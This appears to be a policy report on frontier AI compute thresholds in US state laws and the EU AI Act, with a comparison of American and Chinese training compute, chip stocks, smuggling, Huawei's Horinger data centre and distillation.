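California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Any developer of such a model must publish information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, are classed as "large frontier developers" and must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

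The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own training cost more than $5 million, which would have closed the gap that the EU's rules leave for teacher models. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, with a $500 million revenue test for large developers. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for these developers.

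| Measure | Compute line | Company test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| 2023 executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Report training plans, security and test results | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26, closed models only | None | Obtain licences to export parameters | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
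| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a similar law for large frontier developers and also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. If auditors can see records of chip use, they could find omissions that outsiders would miss.

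California's law and the EU's guidelines treat modified models differently. Under California's law, compute used to train the original model counts towards the modified model's threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The law therefore does not cover a company that only slightly retrains another developer's frontier model.

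### The incentive to undercount

The Beijing Academy gained a world record and press coverage from a larger parameter count. A developer close to a compute threshold has the opposite incentive, because by staying below it the developer avoids testing, reporting and possible fines. Reaching a threshold is not especially expensive. At DeepSeek-V3's average speed per chip and $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million and 10^26 about $160 million. The extra duties may therefore matter more to a small developer than the cost of the last few percent of its training.

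The counting rules leave several legal ways to lower a total:

- *Distillation.* A developer can put most of its compute into a teacher, then release a smaller student with a low total of its own. In the EU this may not free the teacher from regulation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others.
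- *Publishing synthetic data.* A developer that makes its synthetic text publicly accessible no longer has to count the compute used to write it.
- *Splitting a run between companies.* One company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company could add 2.9 × 10^24. The finished model would have taken 1.19 × 10^25, but the second company's share is just under a third of the first's, so neither would automatically face the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could still designate the model.

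Developers also influence how regulators and companies interpret the word "training". The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends leaving repeated forward passes and discarded versions of a model out of the compute count. Excluding the repeated passes is reasonable, since they save memory without improving the model. It is harder to justify excluding discarded versions, because a developer may have trained several to find the best one. Casper and colleagues criticise the group's approach and propose counting all of a project's compute, except for open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. They also recommend itemised reports, so regulators can see what a developer left out, and a separate cost threshold.

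Relabelling is easier to prevent, provided the law tracks parameters from one product to the next, as both the EU's guidelines and California's definition do. But if a developer lies by leaving out compute, outsiders have little to check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research service, discusses how to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

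This is still mostly a concern about what developers could do. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it had commercial reasons, and the rough estimate for GPT-5 is still about ten times the EU threshold. European campaigners have nevertheless asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. In a November 2026 open letter, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare.

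### How many models the lines cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers buy more compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many models such thresholds would cover. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

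"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" (April 2025) projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, it projects 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. When the paper was published, Epoch AI's data showed about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. If the EU's evaluation unit kept its 36 staff, the median projection for 10^25 FLOP would mean four or five models per person.

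Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 235 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. The projection is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if investment accelerates and spreads across more developers. For the start of 2027, the central projection is about 30 models, with 10 in the low-investment scenario and 80 in the high-investment one.

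Probably fewer than 30 models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, though missing compute figures make an exact count impossible. Public estimates put Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above that threshold. Epoch AI's central scenario assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year, but the record less than doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP also suggests that the number above the threshold is rising slowly.

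These projections are not direct estimates of how many models and companies a law would cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, much as the Commission would. But its data leave out many less prominent models, so the true number above a low threshold could be several times higher. Kumar and Manning include models that developers may never offer in Europe, and leave out companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model.

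Tying the threshold to the largest training run could keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Based on the estimate for Astra, that threshold would now be close to the 10^26 in American state laws. Astra's estimated training compute is 94 times the EU's threshold, whereas that of GPT-4, the leading model during the Act's final negotiations, was only about twice the threshold.

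With a moving threshold, a rival's larger training run could change whether the rules apply to a model, but developers need to know this before they start training. The rules would also stop covering a dangerous model once others had trained larger ones, even though it was no safer. The EU instead lets the Commission change the threshold or add benchmarks as technology improves.

### The dispute over thresholds

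Critics and defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree that compute is an imperfect measure, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for deciding which models deserve attention. For example, a developer that puts unusual effort into post-training might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets developers cut pre-training compute tenfold for the same performance. If so, this model could match an older one pre-trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

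In her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold set today will soon cover the wrong models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar case and adds that a model's risks depend on how people use it and what safety work its developer has done.

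The test model supports Hooker's criticism, since its abilities could match those of models the Act regulates more strictly. It less clearly supports her preferred remedies, which are thresholds that adjust over time and a combination of several measures of risk. A threshold that rises with record training compute would leave this model even further below it, so only the other measures could bring the model under the stricter rules. Someone would have to test the model first, and developers can influence benchmark scores too. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells AI models and would bear the cost of stricter rules.

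Heim and Koessler (2024) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that some high-compute models are harmless and some low-compute models are dangerous. They also expect better algorithms to weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, though perhaps gradually. They conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would face closer scrutiny, and the results, rather than the compute total, would determine which safeguards it needs.

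This argument works well for a large but harmless model, which would be cleared after the closer look. It works less well for the test model, which the filter wouldn't select for investigation. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other rules for such cases. In the EU, the Commission could designate the model, but only if it already knew about it. A lower threshold would also cover more models like this one, but it would require many more notices. The added burden is modest if the first step is only a short report, and much greater if the full duties apply immediately, as they do in the EU.

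A third approach is to regulate the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. The joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also lists organisation-level rules as an option, since they avoid arguments about which kinds of compute to count.

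If the rules applied to companies that spend more than a set amount, whether they covered the test model would depend on who made it. OpenAI or Anthropic would easily qualify, and they could not avoid the rules by splitting compute among teacher models, student models and experiments, because all of it appears in the company's total spending. A small company could build a similar model by distillation and stay outside the rules. Revenue is a weaker trigger than spending because a well-funded laboratory may have nothing to sell yet.

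California's law only partly avoids these problems. A developer that has trained a frontier model and earns over $500 million must maintain a company-wide safety framework. But the test model, at less than a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, would not be a frontier model even if OpenAI had made it. A rich company that kept every model below that threshold would not be a frontier developer. A law that applied to companies passing either the compute test or a spending test would cover that company, as well as a smaller developer that trained one very large model.

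## Comparing the United States and China by compute

Ranking the two countries by training compute puts the United States first, but ranking them by announced parameters put China first in 2021 and 2022. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters, while Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion, and Wu Dao 2.0 and BaGuaLu also had more than Switch Transformer.

### Chinese models of 2021 and 2022

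Ding and Xiao give compute figures for 17 of the 26 Chinese models in their study. With the errors in their table corrected, three of the 17 used about as much compute as GPT-3: Yuan 1.0 from the server maker Inspur, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and GLM-130B. The other 14 used less than a quarter as much.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6-10T | China | 10 trillion (mixture of experts) | about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
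| PaLM | United States | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | United States | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | China | 260 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Yuan 1.0 | China | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PanGu-α | China | 207 billion | 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| GPT-3 (2020) | United States | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| PLUG | China | 27 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

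M6-10T has the most parameters in this table and the least training compute. Google's PaLM, a dense model from April 2022, trained on 780 billion tokens and used about seven times as much compute as Yuan 1.0, the largest Chinese training run in the study.

PanGu-α, from Huawei and its partners, is the clearest case of a large model with little training. It had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, or one token for every five parameters. Training used 796 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, 22% of GPT-3's total. It would have needed about 6,000 petaFLOP/s-days to train on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did. Alibaba likewise planned to train its PLUG model on 128 Nvidia A100 chips for 120 days but cut this to 35. Ding and Xiao see both cases as signs that a shortage of compute held back some Chinese models.

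Only three of the 26 developers' papers clearly describe training without Nvidia chips. Chinese AI therefore depended on American hardware just before the United States restricted its sale.

### The largest runs and the stock of chips

Epoch AI's highest estimate for an American model is now 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. Its comparison of the two countries runs to late 2025, and the highest figure there for a Chinese model is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Grok 4, released two months before Qwen3-Max, used about 33 times as much training compute.

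Epoch AI grades the compute estimates for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, its least certain category. If the errors are independent, there is roughly a one in eight chance that Qwen3-Max took more compute to train than Grok 4. A comparison of Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP) with DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.6 × 10^24 FLOP) is more reliable. Grok 3 took about 97 times as much compute, with a 90% interval from 8 to 1,200 times, but other Chinese developers may have trained larger models than DeepSeek.

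Newer Chinese models have probably raised China's record for training compute without closing the gap with the United States. Kimi K3 takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, so training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot would have needed about 1,500 trillion tokens to match Astra's training compute.

To measure a country's stock of chips, analysts convert different models into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Customs records help show where the chips go, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

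*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips. This is higher than its share of compute because China relies more on slower chips. According to the report, the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

A country's total compute depends on whether it is counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad.

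### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China.

Cottier and Bye began with high-resolution satellite images. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much computing equipment a building can run. The buildings in the northern zone had too few cooling towers for powerful AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. Four other buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware.

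Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" in satellite images, and one image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that three of the four buildings were running by August, with 170 megawatts between them. The fourth was due to open in December.

No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these come to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1,112,000, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*:

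81,000 / 1,112,000 ≈ 7%

The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 to 13% of Colossus 2, so the gap is large even if the guess about the chips is far from correct. As a check, the estimate implies that Horinger had received 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of its main sites.

Horinger's size relative to Colossus 2 also depends on the measure. Horinger's computing equipment draws 18% as much power as Colossus 2's. Horinger has about a quarter as many chips, if each Nvidia chip in Colossus 2 equals about 2.5 H100s, as Cottier and Bye estimate for the models used there. Its compute is a smaller fraction of Colossus 2's than either figure because Huawei's chips are slower and do less work per megawatt.

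Even so, Horinger has more capacity than the known Chinese training runs required. If all its chips trained one model at 35% utilisation, the rate DeepSeek achieved, they would perform about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. They could match Qwen3-Max's training compute in six days and reach 10^26 FLOP in six weeks, though Astra's total would take over a year. Huawei's less mature software would probably lengthen these times. The way developers divide their chips among experiments, customers and training may therefore limit Chinese runs as much as the size of the largest sites does.

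Planned construction would not change the comparison much. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and that Colossus 2 will have 1,824,000 a year earlier. DeepSeek plans its own site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 of them would roughly match Horinger's current compute.

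### Export controls as a target and a yardstick

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, reports in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that the government refuses licences for China by default, apart from approved exceptions. Chips are a practical target for export controls because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, and a government can stop a shipment much more easily than it can stop an algorithm from spreading.

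The controls also encourage people to use compute as a measure. If the policy aims to limit China's computing power, the obvious test of its success is how much China has. Supporters and critics can then both use H100-equivalents to argue about whether the policy is working.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses such figures to argue for keeping the controls. It warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would count as three million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the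 processor.

The CFR's argument depends on China accepting the chips. In April 2025 the United States extended its licence requirement to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports.

Sales of the H20 also show a weakness of measuring compute by peak speed. Before the ban, China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with a combined peak speed equal to only about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, over three times the price of an H100. Buyers were apparently paying for something else, probably the H20's fast memory, which makes it useful for running models.

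### Smuggled chips and foreign data centres

Official sales leave out chips that reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total at that time, which implies a total of roughly two million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, are close enough to support the estimate's general size. But the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists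 detect is largely a guess. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%.

Trade records give some further evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though the records do not prove it. In April 2026 Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its figures for Chinese ownership.

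Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally, and the scale of this renting is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about a third of China's own stock, and the upper one is several times that stock. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

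Renting chips abroad affects comparisons of national chip stocks. If a Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, for example, those chips count towards Malaysia's stock. Comparisons of training runs need not be affected, because an estimate based on a model's active parameters and training tokens gives the same compute wherever the chips are. This method fails only if the developer keeps those numbers secret, and closed models from both countries are missing from the record.

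Partial disclosure can also be less informative than it sounds. Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but those two numbers are not enough to calculate the training compute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

### Differences between chips

Conversion to H100-equivalents treats two chips as equal if their peak speeds are equal. A chip's actual performance also depends on how much memory it has, how fast it can access that memory and exchange data with other chips, and how fully the software uses its computing capacity. Huawei is behind Nvidia on software, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their peak speed.

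Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much peak speed per dollar in 4-bit arithmetic, but both chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip is generating text. Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker individual chips by linking 384 of them into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

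These differences have opposing effects. Compared with its share of H100-equivalents, Huawei's share of the world's useful compute could be lower for training and higher for some kinds of inference.

### Distillation and efficient training

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competitors. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July, according to a November Reuters report.

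An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The technical evidence is mixed on how far learning from another model's outputs can make up for having less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Qwen2.5 models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They matched models with several times as much pre-training compute on graduate-level science questions, and models with over a hundred times as much on mathematics. But the smaller models fell further behind R1. On the science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion parameters 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion 33.8%.

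Across a broader range of abilities, the gains are probably smaller. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, a Chinese company that Anthropic has accused of distilling its Claude models, may have obtained 100 billion. Even 100 billion is less than 1% of the tokens used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, so heavy distillation could add very little to the student model's total training compute.

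Chinese developers have also developed efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, invented a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But American companies can read the same papers and copy the methods, and they have more compute for testing ideas. An efficient design reduces the gap between the two countries only if it helps Chinese developers more than American ones.

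### Why the capability gap is smaller

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Much of the apparent contrast between this lag and a 33-fold difference in training compute comes from the units, since the lag is measured in time and the compute difference is a ratio.

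The compute and efficiency of leading models both grow quickly, so a large ratio between two countries can correspond to a short delay. Suppose that developers in both countries have equally good methods at any given date. Then

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 10 each year, effective compute grows 43-fold a year. A tenfold compute gap then gives a lag of about seven months, and a 33-fold gap gives about 11. If the yearly gain from better methods is instead given the wider range of 2-fold to 50-fold, a 33-fold gap could mean a lag of eight to 20 months.

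On the central estimates, Chinese developers have done better than their compute would suggest. To reduce the lag from 11 months to seven, they would have needed an efficiency advantage of about 3.7 times. Distillation alone could account for all of this, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its effect, but a mixture of distillation, better designs and errors in the compute figures would explain it equally well.

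The 33-fold gap also exaggerates the difference between the countries' best models, because the model trained with the most compute did not score highest. In Epoch AI's data, that model, Grok 4, scored 147.4 points, compared with 150 for GPT-5 and 145.3 for Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times Qwen3-Max's compute. By the formula, a fourfold gap corresponds to a lag of less than five months.

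Chinese developers' strong scores may partly reflect training for the tests. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those results put K3 close to the American models, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

The gap may also grow. American companies are building much larger data centres, and Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project and now runs Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

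### Training runs, chip stocks and serving capacity

Comparisons of the two countries often switch between the largest training run, the national stock of chips and the capacity to serve users, which measure different things.

| Quantity | Question it answers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run | How much compute has one developer put into one model? | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (Qwen3-Max, 2025) |
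| Chip stock | How much computing hardware does the country have for all its AI work? | 72% of compute sold since 2022 | About 10% |
| Serving capacity | How much work can its chips do for users? | No direct figure; the chip stock is a rough guide | No direct figure; the chip stock is a rough guide |

A country with many chips can still have a modest largest training run if many companies share them. Each company also uses only part of its compute for the final run. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A country with few chips could train one very large model by concentrating them on a single project.

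Ownership also doesn't determine who benefits from a stock of chips. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the programming company Cursor use them too.

Serving capacity depends on the models as well as the chips. DeepSeek V4 does less than half as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3, so it can usually serve more people on the same hardware. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips. This index should make future national comparisons more accurate than H100-equivalents do.

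Many Chinese models are open-weight, so China's own serving capacity does not limit how widely people use them. An American company such as Fireworks can run Kimi K3 on chips in the United States. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that developers have made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. People can run those models on any suitable hardware, and this use is not counted in China's chip stock or its training compute totals.
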